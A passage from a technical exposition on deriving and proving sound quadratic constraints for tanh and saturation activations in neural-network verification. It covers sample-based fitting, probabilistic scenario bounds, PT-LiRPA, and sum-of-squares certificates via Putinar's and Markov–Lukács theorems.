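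Their algorithm checks each candidate on the full sets. If a candidate fails, the algorithm finds points where it is wrong, adds them to the samples and fits again. Khalife and colleagues do not describe such a loop. In their method, the user chooses the samples in advance, and only candidates that pass the sum-of-squares check enter the final family.

### The published fits

Khalife and colleagues fitted tanh and the unit saturation with these settings:

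| | tanh on [−20, 20] | Saturation on [−5, 5] |
|---|---|---|
| Subdomains, upper-bounding | [−4, −1.5] and [−2, 0] | [−5, −1.2] and [−1.5, −0.5] |
| Subdomains, lower-bounding | [−2, −0.7] and [−1.2, −0.5] | none |
| Global samples | 5,000 | 500 |
| Margin γ̄ | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Coefficient penalty ρ | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Weight of local slack | 10 | 10 |
| Weight of global slack | 1 | 1 |
| Weight of exterior slack | 10 | 5 |
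| Fitted constraints, with mirror images | 8 | 4 |
| Analytic constraints | 1 | 1 |

All the subdomains are in the left half of the domain because every constraint on either function has a mirror image, like the parabola constraint earlier. Reversing the signs of c₄ and c₅ gives the mirror image, so an upper bound on the left becomes a lower bound on the right. Symmetry therefore halves the number of fits and proofs, with four fits giving eight constraints for tanh and two fits giving four for the saturation.

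The analytic constraint in both families is 1 − y² ≥ 0, which needs no fitting. The saturation needs no lower-bounding fits on the left because its flat piece there lies exactly on y = −1, so this constraint already gives the tightest possible lower bound. Tanh is close to −1 far to the left, but around x = −1 it is well above −1, and the two lower-bounding fits cover that region.

The subdomains in the table do not cover the whole domain, although the method's general description requires it. With their mirror images, those for tanh cover only [−4, 4], and those for the saturation leave out the points between −0.5 and 0.5. No candidate was therefore shaped specifically for the missing parts, but this does not affect soundness, because the global samples and the later proofs cover the full domain. Beyond ±4, tanh is within 0.001 of its limits, so the output bound is nearly exact on one side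 of the curve. The bound on the other side depends on how well candidates fitted nearer the centre extend outwards.

A unit of slack is penalized less at a global sample than at an exterior one, even though excluding a point of the graph makes the candidate invalid and including an exterior point only makes it looser. The number of samples compensates for this to some extent. If the 5,000 global samples for tanh are evenly spaced, there are 125 in each unit of x, and a candidate that excludes a long stretch of the curve is penalized at every sample in it. Excluding a short stretch adds a smaller penalty, so the weights alone do not rule out a candidate that does this.

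### Choices left to the user

The user has to choose the subdomains, samples, margin and weights, and decide whether each candidate should bound the curve from above or below. The exterior points probably matter most, since they are the only part of the program that shrinks the region. For the saturation, Khalife and colleagues combined uniformly generated exterior points with individually selected target points. The numbers of local and exterior samples are in their code repository but not in the paper. They report only one group of settings for each function, so it is hard to say how much skill or trial and error a good fit requires.

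A good fit in this sense is also not necessarily the tightest one. Once q is at most −γ̄ at every exterior sample, the objective gains nothing from shrinking the region further. The candidate q_B shows how much room this can leave. On the graph of the saturation, 44q_B never falls below 30.8, so subtracting 30 from it gives another valid constraint,

$$5x^2+25y^2+58xy+93x-25y+14 \ge 0,$$

which allows a strictly smaller region. The largest y allowed falls from −0.47 to −0.73 at x = −1, and from −0.88 to −0.96 at x = −5. The original fit was looser because the margin kept its boundary away from the graph samples. A user could lower the constant of any proved candidate in this way until the proof fails, although Khalife and colleagues do not mention doing so.

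Minimising the area of the region directly would be more natural, but it is a much harder problem. *Simple Approximations of Semialgebraic Sets and their Applications to Control* (2015) states the general problem of finding, among polynomials p of a given degree, the one whose region contains a given set and has the smallest volume. If the set is convex and p is quadratic, the answer is the Löwner–John ellipsoid, the unique ellipsoid of smallest volume containing the set. The graph of tanh is not convex, and an ellipse around all of it would describe it poorly. The useful quadratics often have unbounded regions, such as y ≤ x²/4 + x from the first section, whose area is finite only after the domain and the other constraints bound it.

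No formula gives the volume of such a region in terms of the polynomial's coefficients. *Minimum volume semialgebraic sets for robust estimation* (2012) concludes from this that there is no hope of solving the problem globally, and minimises a simpler quantity instead. Straight lines are easier because the area between a line and the curve below it is a linear function of the line's two coefficients. Some tools that fit linear bounds minimise this area directly.

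Finding the smallest region for each quadratic separately may not give the smallest intersection, because the program for a single candidate does not include the others. A quadratic that is loose by itself can remove a corner that the others leave.

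## Why agreement at the samples is not a proof

The candidate q_C in the previous section excluded a true point between two of its samples. Samples that lie much closer together can miss an error too. For the unit saturation on [−5, 5], consider

$$q(x,y) = (y+1)(0.5x+0.45-y).$$

The region where q ≥ 0 is the double wedge between the horizontal line y = −1 and the slanted line y = 0.5x + 0.45. Suppose a user tests the candidate at 50 evenly spaced inputs, x = −4.9, −4.7, …, 4.9. On the graph, y depends on x, so q becomes a function of x alone:

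$$q = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{for } -5 \le x \le -1,\\ (x+1)(0.45-0.5x) & \text{for } -1 \le x \le 1,\\ x-1.1 & \text{for } 1 \le x \le 5. \end{cases}$$

The function q is negative only between 0.9 and 1.1, two neighbouring test points where it equals zero. The candidate therefore passes all 50 tests, although q = −0.1 at the corner, x = 1. The slanted line meets the graph at the two test points and cuts off the corner between them.

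At x = 1 the candidate allows no output above 0.95, but the saturation returns 1. A verifier that relied on the candidate could certify that a neuron with inputs in [−5, 1] never outputs more than 0.95, which is false. Random test points could also miss the gap, which covers 2% of the domain. The probability that 50 uniformly random points all miss it is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

### Bounding the drop between samples

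The tests do prove something if the user knows how fast q can change. Write g(x) for the value of q at the graph point with input x. Suppose that g changes by at most L per unit of x, and that the samples lie h apart, with the first and last at most h/2 from the ends of the domain. Every x is then within h/2 of a sample, so if g is nonnegative at the samples,

$$g(x) \ge -\frac{Lh}{2} \quad \text{on the whole domain.}$$

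In the example, g has slope 0 on the left piece, −x − 0.05 on the middle piece and 1 on the right piece. The steepest slope is −1.05, just before the corner, so L = 1.05. With h = 0.2, q is at least −0.105 everywhere on the graph, and adding 0.105 to it gives a valid constraint. Adding 0.1 would be enough, since the true minimum is −0.1. (LinSyn, a tool that fits linear bounds, also repairs its candidates with a shift.)

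The value of L needs its own proof. Between neighbouring test points, g changes at an average rate of at most 1, so an estimate from the samples would have been too low. For tanh on [−20, 20], a safe value follows from the coefficients, because the outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the slopes between 0 and 1:

$$L = 40|c_1| + 2|c_2| + 21|c_3| + |c_4| + |c_5|.$$

A candidate needs no repair if g is at least Lh/2 at every sample, because g then cannot fall below zero between them. The candidate q_B from the previous section never falls below 0.70 on the graph over [−5, 5], and it changes by at most L = 5.55 per unit of x. With 40 test points spaced 0.25 apart, it can drop by at most 0.694 between any input and the nearest test point. Those 40 evaluations and the value of L would therefore prove that q_B is nonnegative on the graph over this interval. The margin γ̄ in the fit can also guarantee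 nonnegativity between samples, provided that the graph samples are dense enough and none of them uses slack.

### Why the method stays with scalar functions

The graph of an activation function is a curve, so one row of samples covers it, and the resulting constraint applies to every neuron that uses the function. A constraint on several neurons at once would need a grid in several dimensions, which grows as quickly as the grid of ACAS Xu inputs did. With fifty values per input, ten neurons would need about 10¹⁷ points. The spacing must also be smaller, because the centre of a square or cube is further from its corners than the middle of an interval is from its ends.

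Random sampling faces the same growth. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, bound the chance that n uniformly random inputs come close to the true minimum of a function with d inputs. If the function changes by at most L per unit of distance, the smallest sampled value is within Δ of the minimum with probability at least

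$$1-\exp\left(-n\left(\frac{\Delta}{L}\right)^{d}\frac{\pi^{d/2}}{\Gamma(d/2+1)}\right).$$

The last factor is the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius 1. At least one sample must land within Δ/L of the point where the minimum occurs. For Δ/L = 0.1 and a failure probability of one in a million, the formula gives about 70 samples in one dimension, 260,000 in five and 54 billion in ten.

Even these numbers are optimistic. The formula assumes that the whole ball lies inside a region of volume 1, but the minimum may be at a corner of the input box, where only 1/2^d of the ball is inside the box. An MNIST image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, too many for this kind of guarantee to be feasible.

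### Discarding the candidate or fitting again

Khalife and colleagues drop every candidate that fails their sum-of-squares check. This is always safe, because removing a constraint can only enlarge the allowed region, but it loosens the description wherever the dropped candidate was tight. They do not report how many candidates failed.

Shifting the constant keeps the candidate but loosens it everywhere, including where it was exact. In the saturation example, the original candidate allows no y above −1 at x = −5, but after the shift of 0.105 it allows values up to −0.91 there.

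A new fit can put the change where it is needed. Return the violating point (1, 1) to the samples, and suppose for simplicity that the fit can only move the slanted line up or down. The candidate is then (y + 1)(0.5x + t − y), with t as the only unknown. At (1, 1) it equals 2(t − 0.5), so t must be at least 0.5. Taking t = 0.5 gives

$$(y+1)(0.5x+0.5-y) \ge 0.$$

On the three pieces of the graph, the left-hand side is 0, (1 − x²)/2 and x − 1, so the constraint is valid, and one extra sample was enough here. The constraint also remains exact from above at x = −5.

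With all six coefficients free, the new fit may fail somewhere else, and the user has to repeat the step, as in the loop of Chen and colleagues. For scalar functions, the loop must stop if every fit keeps q at or above a margin γ̄ at all the returned points, without slack, and no candidate changes faster than L along the graph. Each new violation must be more than γ̄/L away from every earlier one, since q has to fall from γ̄ to below zero. On a domain of width 10, with L = 1 and γ̄ = 0.01, the loop can find at most 1,000 violations. If the fit may use slack at the returned points, this argument fails, and the same violation can keep coming back.

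The loop also needs a way to find violations. For the saturation, it can minimise a quadratic on each of three intervals. For other functions, an SMT solver (a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas) can either return a violating point or prove that there is none. A sum-of-squares search is less informative when it fails, because it can fail even if the candidate is valid.

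### Accepting a small probability of error

Control engineers often face problems with infinitely many constraints, one for each possible value of an uncertain quantity. In the scenario approach, they draw a random sample of these constraints, solve the problem with only that sample, and use a theorem to bound the fraction of the other constraints that the solution can violate. Fitting a quadratic to a graph has the same structure, since each x gives one linear inequality in the six coefficients.

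The theorem has two parameters. The violation level ε is the share of constraints that the solution may break, measured with the probability distribution that produced the sample. The parameter β is the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample, for which the theorem promises nothing. For a problem with d unknowns, Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, give the condition

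$$N \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta}+d\right).$$

With that many samples, the solution violates at most a fraction ε of the constraints with probability at least 1 − β. For six coefficients, ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁶, the condition requires 39,632 samples.

Earlier versions of this condition required far more samples. In *A new bound on the generalization rate of sampled convex programs*, Calafiore and Campi replaced a requirement proportional to 1/β with one that grows only with log(1/β). The table applies each condition to the same case.

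| Condition on the number of samples N | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| Calafiore and Campi's earlier bound, d/(εβ) | 6,000,000,000 |
| Their improved bound, (2/ε)ln(1/β) + 2d + (2d/ε)ln(2/ε) | 118,854 |
| The bound in Campi and colleagues, (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d) | 39,632 |
| The exact binomial condition behind it | about 25,400 |

The exact condition on N is that the probability of at most d − 1 successes in N independent trials, each with success probability ε, does not exceed β. No smaller N works in general, because some problems meet this bound with equality.

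The theorem requires a convex problem and independent samples from a single distribution. Calafiore and Campi also assume that the optimum is unique whenever a solution exists, mainly to simplify the proof. Khalife and colleagues' fit is convex and has a unique optimal set of coefficients, but it allows slack at the graph samples, so it does not enforce the sampled constraints as the theorem requires. Removing that slack would fix this, and the stricter program would always have a solution because the constant function q = γ̄ satisfies every inequality on the graph. The exterior samples can keep their slack, since the six coefficients determine how much each one needs.

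In practice, the violation probability can be far below the guaranteed bound. Calafiore and Campi designed a controller with six unknowns for ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001, which required 5,170 samples. They then tested the controller on six million new samples and estimated a violation probability of 0.0000115, almost 900 times smaller than the permitted 0.01.

A user can also test a finished candidate on fresh random points. If 13,809 points all pass, the candidate fails on at most 0.1% of the domain, with the same confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁶. This test works for any candidate, including one from a fit with slack, because the new points did not influence it. *Repetitive Scenario Design* (Calafiore, 2017) combines the two steps by solving a scenario problem, testing the solution on new samples and repeating both steps if the test fails.

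### What the scenario guarantee leaves open

The permitted 0.1% can contain the most important part of the graph. On [−5, 5] it is an interval of length 0.01, which is wide enough for this version of the failing candidate:

$$(y+1)(0.5x+0.4975-y) \ge 0.$$

The constraint is false for x between 0.995 and 1.005 and excludes the true output at the corner. A neuron with a bias of 1 and very small weights could receive inputs only from that interval. The constraint would then be false for every input to the network, even though it holds on 99.9% of the domain.

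Using the same constraint at many neurons makes the problem worse. Even if each neuron's input were uniform on [−5, 5], different network inputs could put different neurons' inputs in the bad interval. In a network with 300 neurons, the constraint could then be false at one or more neurons for up to 30% of network inputs.

Random samples are also a poor use of computation for a scalar function with a known L. Spacing the 39,632 points evenly over [−5, 5] would put them 0.00025 apart. A candidate with L = 1.05 that was nonnegative at all of them could then fall no lower than −0.00013 on the graph. This bound is certain, so a tiny upward shift turns the candidate into a verified constraint.

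The scenario approach is more useful when the uncertain quantity has many dimensions, because the number of samples depends on the number of unknowns in the problem, not that dimension. It also needs no value of L. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) describes its use against random disturbances, where a small probability of violation has a clear meaning. *Robust Model Predictive Control via Scenario Optimization* (2012) nevertheless recommends deterministic methods for problems they can handle, especially if the application needs a deterministic guarantee.

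### PT-LiRPA: sampled bounds inside a network

Marzari and colleagues accept a probabilistic guarantee for a whole network. Their method, PT-LiRPA, estimates the preactivation bounds for a linear verifier such as CROWN by running the network on random inputs from the input set and recording the smallest and largest value each neuron receives. These sampled intervals are narrower than those of interval arithmetic, so they allow tighter lines. But they can be too narrow, because the samples may miss a neuron's true extremes.

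To compensate, Marzari and colleagues widen each interval with a formula from extreme value theory, the statistics of very large and very small observations. Let Y₁ and Y₂ be the smallest and second-smallest sampled values. The lower bound becomes

$$Y_1-\frac{Y_2-Y_1}{(1-p)^{-a}-1},$$

where p is the permitted probability of error. The number a, which they estimate from the samples, describes how rare values near the minimum are: the chance of a value within t of it is roughly proportional to tᵃ. The upper bound is similar. For m neurons, they state that all the intervals are correct with probability at least 1 − 2mp, and they choose p to make this 99%.

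The exponent in the printed formula appears to need correcting to −1/a. When the sample is large, Y₁'s distance from the true minimum is at most r times Y₂'s distance with probability rᵃ. The printed correction is large enough only if that ratio is at most (1 − p)ᵃ, which has probability (1 − p)^(a²). This equals the intended 1 − p only when a = 1. A sum of five uniformly random inputs has a = 5, so its error probability would be about 25 times the intended one. If every neuron had a = 5, the guarantee for the network would fall from 99% to 75%.

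Their small example shows that a corrected interval can miss part of the true range. For a network with two inputs, they drew 10,000 samples and applied the correction directly to the output. The resulting upper bound was 18.83, below the true maximum of 18.89. They use this example to argue for combining the sampled intervals with linear bounds, whose looseness can cover such a gap. The combination gave an upper bound of 24.23.

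On six MNIST networks, increasing the number of samples from 10,000 to 350,000 reduced the average correction only from 10.2% to 8.3% of the smallest sampled value.

The experiments nevertheless show how much loose preactivation bounds weaken a linear verifier. On seven image classifiers, with ten images each, PT-LiRPA certified perturbations 1.6 to 3.6 times as large as CROWN did. On six of them, it also did better than randomized smoothing, which adds noise to the input. On an MNIST network for which an exact solver could find the true output ranges, PT-LiRPA's intervals contained all ten ranges and were narrower than those of α-CROWN, a later version of CROWN.

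Marzari and colleagues also added the method to α,β-CROWN and ran it on problems from past verification contests:

| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN: safe / unsafe / unknown | With PT-LiRPA: safe / unsafe / unknown | Total time, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, property 3 | 42 / 3 / 0 | 42 / 3 / 0 | 26 s, 16 s |
| TLLVerifyBench | 15 / 17 / 0 | 15 / 17 / 0 | 90 s, 92 s |
| CIFAR bias field | 69 / 1 / 2 | 71 / 1 / 0 | 1,554 s, 409 s |
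| TinyImageNet | 15 / 3 / 6 | 21 / 3 / 0 | 1,430 s, 426 s |

PT-LiRPA's totals match α,β-CROWN's on the two benchmarks that α,β-CROWN solved completely. On the other two, PT-LiRPA reported all eight unresolved cases as safe, and no sound method in the comparison confirmed those answers. If any of the eight cases has a rare counterexample, random sampling could easily miss it. The counterexamples planted by Zhou and colleagues would test this well, but Marzari and colleagues did not use them.

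### When finitely many checks are enough

Some statements about infinitely many points follow from finitely many checks, with no need for a value of L and no remaining probability of error. Polynomial equations are the simplest case. A nonzero polynomial of degree at most two in one variable has at most two zeros, so two such polynomials that agree at three points are equal everywhere.

On the left piece of the saturation, where y = −1, the parabola constraint from the first section reduces to x²/4 + x + 1. This expression and the square (x/2 + 1)² have the same values at x = −4, −2 and 0, namely 1, 0 and 1. Both are quadratics, so agreeing at three points makes them equal for every x, and the constraint is nonnegative because a square is. Checking only that the constraint is nonnegative at those three points would not have proved that it is nonnegative elsewhere.

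Cifuentes and Parrilo (2017), in *Sampling Algebraic Varieties for Sum of Squares Programs*, extend this idea to the solution sets of polynomial equations in several variables. To prove that a polynomial p is nonnegative on such a set, they look for a sum of squares F that equals p at sampled points. The samples are sufficient if every polynomial of the relevant degree that vanishes at all of them also vanishes on the whole set. In that case, p − F vanishes on the whole set, so p equals F there. If the set does not split into separate pieces, the number of real samples needed is the dimension of the space of relevant polynomials, provided the points are in general position. Quadratics in one variable have three coefficients, which is why three points were enough above.

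If the set splits into several pieces, each piece needs its own samples. Cifuentes and Parrilo give the example y² = 1, which consists of the lines y = 1 and y = −1. The polynomial x² − y + 1 equals x² on the first line and x² + 2 on the second, so samples from the first line alone cannot show that the polynomial differs from x² on the second. The saturation graph also has several pieces, so a proof has to treat each one.

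Tanh is not a polynomial, but checking that a straight line stays above or below it on an interval also takes only a few points. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) uses this to prove that a network is robust without revealing its weights. Its cryptographic proofs cannot test a line at every point of an interval, so it identifies the points that are enough to check.

For an upper line ax + b with a > 0, the height above the curve is smallest either at an end of the interval or at a point where the curve has slope a. An S-shaped function such as tanh, sigmoid or arctan has at most two points with a given slope. The line is therefore valid on the whole interval exactly when it is valid at both ends and at any of those points inside the interval.

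For tanh on [−3, 3] and a = 0.36, the two points are x = ±1.099, where tanh is ±0.8. The line y = 0.36x + 0.41 lies above the curve at both points and at both ends of the interval, so it is a valid upper bound. The line y = 0.36x + 0.402 lies above the curve at all seven whole numbers from −3 to 3, but it is not a valid bound, because at x = 1.099 its height is 0.7975, which is below the curve's 0.8.

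Knowing which of the two points lie inside the interval would reveal something about the secret weights, so Zhong and colleagues use slightly stronger conditions that do not depend on which points are inside. They show that the lines chosen by CROWN satisfy these conditions. With this test, they produced proofs for tanh networks with 2.9 million parameters in about five and a half minutes. The proofs apply to a version of the network with rounded numbers.

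The same reasoning shows whether any quadratic candidate holds for the saturation. On each straight piece, the candidate is a quadratic in x, so its minimum is at an end of the piece or at the vertex of the parabola. For the failing candidate, it is enough to check x = −5, −1, −0.05, 1 and 5, where the values are 0, 0, 0.451, −0.1 and 3.9. The value at x = 1 is negative, so the constraint does not hold.

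For a quadratic candidate on tanh, the points to check are the solutions of

$$2c_1x + c_3y + c_4 + (2c_2y + c_3x + c_5)(1-y^2) = 0, \qquad y = \tanh x.$$

This equation generally contains both x and tanh x, so its solutions have no simple formula. To avoid solving it, Khalife and colleagues replace tanh with polynomials whose errors they can bound, then search for a sum-of-squares proof.

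## Proving a candidate with sums of squares

The square of a real number is never negative, so a polynomial that is a sum of squares is nonnegative everywhere. For example, 5x² + 195 is the sum of the squares of √5·x and √195. Writing a polynomial this way proves that it is nonnegative without testing individual points.

A constraint only has to hold on the graph, so its proof can also use the inequalities that describe the graph. On the right piece of the saturation, where y = 1 and x ≥ 1, the earlier candidate q_B satisfies 44q_B = 5x² + 151x + 44. This polynomial equals −102 at x = −1, so it is not a sum of squares. But

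$$5x^2+151x+44 = (5x^2+195) + 151(x-1),$$

and both terms on the right are nonnegative when x ≥ 1.

In general, take the set of points where the polynomials g₁, …, g_m are all nonnegative. A certificate that q ≥ 0 on this set is an identity

$$q = \sigma_0 + \sigma_1 g_1 + \dots + \sigma_m g_m$$

in which every σ is a sum of squares. The polynomials σ₁, …, σ_m are the multipliers. At any point of the set, every term on the right is nonnegative, so q is too. To check a certificate, one expands the right-hand side and compares coefficients. A false candidate cannot have one, because at a point where q is negative the two sides would have different signs.

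An equation h = 0 can be written as two inequalities, h ≥ 0 and −h ≥ 0. Its multiplier is then a difference of two sums of squares. This difference can be any polynomial r, since r = ¼(r + 1)² − ¼(r − 1)².

Newton and Papachristodoulou use such certificates for all the neurons of a network at once. Khalife and colleagues use them for one activation function at a time, so each certificate involves only two variables, x and y.

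### The search as an SDP

To find a certificate by computer, we write each sum of squares using a matrix. Let u be the vector of all monomials up to degree d. Cifuentes and Parrilo recall that a polynomial of degree at most 2d is a sum of squares exactly when it equals uᵀQu for some symmetric matrix Q with no negative eigenvalues.

In the example above, suppose the multiplier of x − 1 is an unknown number τ ≥ 0. What remains must be a sum of squares:

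$$5x^2+(151-\tau)x+44+\tau = \begin{bmatrix}1 & x\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}44+\tau & (151-\tau)/2\\ (151-\tau)/2 & 5\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}1\\ x\end{bmatrix}.$$

The matrix has no negative eigenvalues when 5(44 + τ) ≥ (151 − τ)²/4, which holds for τ between about 97.8 and 224.2. Any value in that range gives a proof. Setting τ = 151 makes the off-diagonal entries zero, so the squares are easy to see.

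For polynomials of higher degree, the matrix is not unique. With u = (1, x, x²), the middle entry and the two off-diagonal corner entries all contribute to the coefficient of x². The polynomial x⁴ + 1 therefore has several matrices, which give different sums of squares, such as (x²)² + 1² and (x² − 1)² + 2x².

Matching the coefficients on the two sides of a certificate gives linear equations in the entries of all these matrices. These equations and the eigenvalue conditions together form an SDP. The SDP needs no objective, since any solution is a proof. If the multipliers are constants, the method is the S-procedure, which is also used to combine the constraints of a whole network.

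The coefficients of q also enter the equations linearly, so an SDP could find a quadratic and its certificates together, and every solution would give a verified constraint. Khalife and colleagues keep the two steps separate, so fitting only requires solving a quadratic program with six main unknowns.

### The saturation, piece by piece

The saturation graph consists of three line segments, each with its own equation and range of x. Khalife and colleagues run a separate search, with its own multipliers, on each piece of such a graph. The candidate is verified if every search succeeds.

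For one family of candidates, the whole proof fits on a few lines. Let a be a number between 0 and 1, and take

$$q(x,y) = (y+1)(ax+1-a-y).$$

The region where q ≥ 0 is the double wedge between the horizontal line y = −1 and a line of slope a through the upper corner of the graph, (1, 1).

On the left piece, y = −1, so the first factor is zero and q = 0. On the middle piece, y = x, and

$$q = (1+x)(1-a-(1-a)x) = (1-a)(1+x)(1-x).$$

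On the right piece, y = 1, and q = 2(ax − a) = 2a(x − 1).

These expressions lead directly to certificates in x and y:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{left } (y+1=0):&\quad q=(ax+1-a-y)\,(y+1)\\
\text{middle } (y-x=0,\ 1-x^2\ge 0):&\quad q=(1-a)(1-x^2)+(ax-a-x-y)(y-x)\\
\text{right } (y-1=0,\ x-1\ge 0):&\quad q=2a\,(x-1)+(ax-a-y-1)(y-1).
\end{aligned}$$

Each of the factors y + 1, y − x and y − 1 is zero on its own piece, so its multiplier can be any polynomial. The multipliers of the two inequalities are the constants 1 − a and 2a, which are both nonnegative exactly when 0 ≤ a ≤ 1. None of the certificates uses the domain's endpoints, −5 and 5, so the constraint holds for every real x.

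With a = 0.5, this is the repaired candidate from the previous section. The version that failed there is negative at x = 1, so it has no certificate.

The two ends of the family are familiar constraints. At a = 0, q is 1 − y², the output bound. At a = 1, it is (y + 1)(x − y), a sector centred at the lower corner. For a between 0 and 1, q is the sum of these two with weights 1 − a and a, so a verifier that already uses both gains nothing by adding it.

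### Putinar's theorem and failed searches

Mihai Putinar proved in 1993 that q has a certificate if two conditions hold. The first is that q is strictly positive at every point of the set. The second, called the Archimedean condition, is that for some number N, the polynomial N − x² − y² itself has a certificate from g₁, …, g_m. This amounts to an algebraic proof that the set is bounded.

The middle piece of the saturation satisfies the first condition with N = 2, because

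$$2-x^2-y^2 = 2(1-x^2) - (y+x)(y-x).$$

For any other bounded set, a user can satisfy the condition by adding N − x² − y² ≥ 0 to the list of inequalities, with N large enough that the set stays the same.

Putinar's theorem puts no limit on the degree of the multipliers, but an SDP must fix one in advance. A search can therefore fail because the chosen degree is too low. Suppose a user describes the middle piece by the two inequalities 1 + x ≥ 0 and 1 − x ≥ 0, instead of by 1 − x² ≥ 0, and allows only constant multipliers. Subtracting constant multiples of 1 + x and 1 − x from 1 − x² always leaves the term −x², so the rest is never a sum of squares. The search fails, although 1 − x² is nonnegative on the whole piece. With multipliers of degree two it succeeds:

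$$1-x^2 = \tfrac12(1-x)^2(1+x)+\tfrac12(1+x)^2(1-x).$$

If q is zero somewhere on the set, the theorem does not apply, and there may be no certificate of any degree. *Optimal degree bounds for sum-of-squares representations* (Taveira Blomenhofer, Gribling and colleagues, 2026) discusses the polynomial (1 − x²)(1 − y²) on the square described by 1 − x² ≥ 0 and 1 − y² ≥ 0. The polynomial is nonnegative there because both factors are, but it has no certificate.

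The polynomial is zero on the edge x = 1, so every term of a certificate would have to be zero there too. The multiplier of 1 − y² must therefore contain the factor (1 − x)², because a sum of squares that is zero along a line is divisible by the square of the line's equation. For the same reason, the multiplier of 1 − x² contains (1 − y)², and σ₀ contains both factors. Along the diagonal toward the corner (1, 1), every term of the certificate shrinks at least as fast as the cube of the distance to the corner, but the polynomial shrinks only like the square, so the certificate cannot equal the polynomial.

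Adding the product of the two inequalities to the list as a third inequality fixes this. Adding a small constant ε to the polynomial also works because it makes the polynomial strictly positive, but a smaller ε requires a higher degree.

Taveira Blomenhofer and colleagues determined how fast the degree must grow in the worst case, with proofs checked in the Lean proof assistant. Let the error at level k be the smallest constant that one must add to a nonnegative polynomial before it has a certificate with terms of degree at most 2k. Under the Archimedean condition, the error is at most a constant times (log k)⁴/k². It is at most a constant times 1/k⁴ if, in addition, the inequalities that hold with equality at any point of the set have linearly independent gradients there. The middle piece of the saturation graph, as described above, meets both conditions. The outer pieces also meet them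 once their descriptions include the ends of the domain, −5 and 5, which makes the pieces bounded. But the constants depend on q and on the set, so a user cannot work out from these rates which degree is enough for a particular candidate.

A failed search therefore does not refute a candidate. The degree may have been too low, a zero of q may rule out a certificate, or numerical error may have kept the solver from finding one.

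### Curves and polynomials in one variable

These difficulties largely disappear when the graph is a polynomial curve y = p(x). Substituting p(x) for y turns q into a polynomial in x alone,

$$h(x) = q(x,p(x)),$$

and the candidate is valid exactly when h is nonnegative on an interval.

Polynomials in one variable are much easier to certify. Schmüdgen (2020) proves by factoring in *Ten Lectures on the Moment Problem* that every such polynomial that is nonnegative on the whole real line is a sum of squares. Its real roots must have even multiplicity, or it would change sign, so they contribute squares. Its other roots come in conjugate pairs, and each pair contributes a factor (x − u)² + v². Products of these factors are also sums of squares. The result can fail for polynomials in two variables. The Motzkin polynomial, x⁴y² + x²y⁴ + 1 − 3x²y², is nonnegative everywhere but is not a sum of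 squares.

For an interval [l, r], the corresponding result is the Markov–Lukács theorem. If h is nonnegative on the interval and has degree at most 2n, there are polynomials s and t of degrees at most n and n − 1 with

$$h(x) = s(x)^2 + (x-l)(r-x)\,t(x)^2.$$

If the degree is at most 2n + 1, there are polynomials s and t of degree at most n with

$$h(x) = (x-l)\,s(x)^2 + (r-x)\,t(x)^2.$$

According to *Linear Operators on Polynomials and K-Positivity Preserver* (2026), Markov proved the more precise version in 1906, before Lukács.

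Unlike Putinar's theorem, this one allows h to be zero on the interval and gives the degrees in advance. If the SDP with those degrees has no solution, the candidate is false. On a straight piece of the saturation, h has degree at most two, so s is linear and t is a constant. If p has degree seven, h has degree at most 14, and the search needs an 8×8 matrix and a 7×7 matrix. A search in x and y up to the same degree would use 36 monomials, so its largest matrix would be 36×36.

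Whether a certificate exists can still depend on which inequality describes the interval. Taveira Blomenhofer and colleagues recount an example of Stengle's that describes [−1, 1] by (1 − x²)³ ≥ 0. This is the same interval that 1 − x² ≥ 0 describes, because cubing preserves sign, but 1 − x² no longer has a certificate. If 1 − x² were equal to σ₀ + σ₁(1 − x²)³, with σ₀ and σ₁ sums of squares, then σ₀ would be zero at x = 1. A sum of squares has at least a double root wherever it is zero, and the other term has at least a triple root at x = 1. The right side would therefore have at least a double root there, but 1 − x² has only a single root.

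Adding ε makes a certificate possible again. At level k, the smallest ε that works is exactly 1/(k(k − 2)), so ε = 0.0001 requires k = 102 and terms of degree up to 204. With the ordinary description, 1 − x² is its own certificate. A bad description can therefore make the search impractical. *Convergence rate of the moment-SOS hierarchy for univariate polynomial optimization* (Henrion and Safey El Din, 2026) proves that the error still shrinks to zero, at least as fast as 1/k², for every polynomial description of a bounded set on the line.

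### Replacing tanh with polynomials

Substituting tanh x for y gives an expression such as x²/4 + x + 0.05 − tanh x, which is not a polynomial, so a computer cannot prove it nonnegative by matching coefficients. *Axiomatic Positivstellensätze for Function Algebras over Ordered Fields* (Kim, Gehret and colleagues, 2026) gives explicit formulas for certificates for continuous functions. But when there are no side conditions, the formula for a positive function g reduces to g = (√|g|)². This identity holds only where g is nonnegative, so checking it is as hard as the original problem.

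The usual approach is to replace the function with polynomials and prove a bound on the error. *Certification of inequalities involving transcendental functions* (2013) used quadratics to bound functions such as cos and exp, then certified the resulting polynomial problems with SDPs. The method proved tight inequalities from Flyspeck, a project to verify Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. In *Certification of Real Inequalities* (2014), Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues extended the method to limit the size of the polynomial problems by accepting coarser approximations.

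Khalife and colleagues do the same for a single function. If |tanh x − p(x)| ≤ ε on a piece of the domain, the graph over that piece lies inside the band

$$-\varepsilon \le y-p(x) \le \varepsilon.$$

The band has a polynomial description, so the search for certificates applies to it. A candidate that is nonnegative on the whole band is also nonnegative on the graph. The candidate does not change, and the polynomial p appears only in the proof.

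They divide [−20, 20] at 0, ±1, ±2.5, ±4 and ±6. On each of the eight inner pieces, p is a degree-seven polynomial that agrees with tanh at the eight Chebyshev nodes. On the two tails, p is constant. With four fitted candidates and ten pieces, there are 40 searches.

For eight nodes x₁, …, x₈, the interpolation error is

$$\tanh x-p(x) = \frac{\tanh^{(8)}(\xi)}{8!}\,(x-x_1)(x-x_2)\cdots(x-x_8),$$

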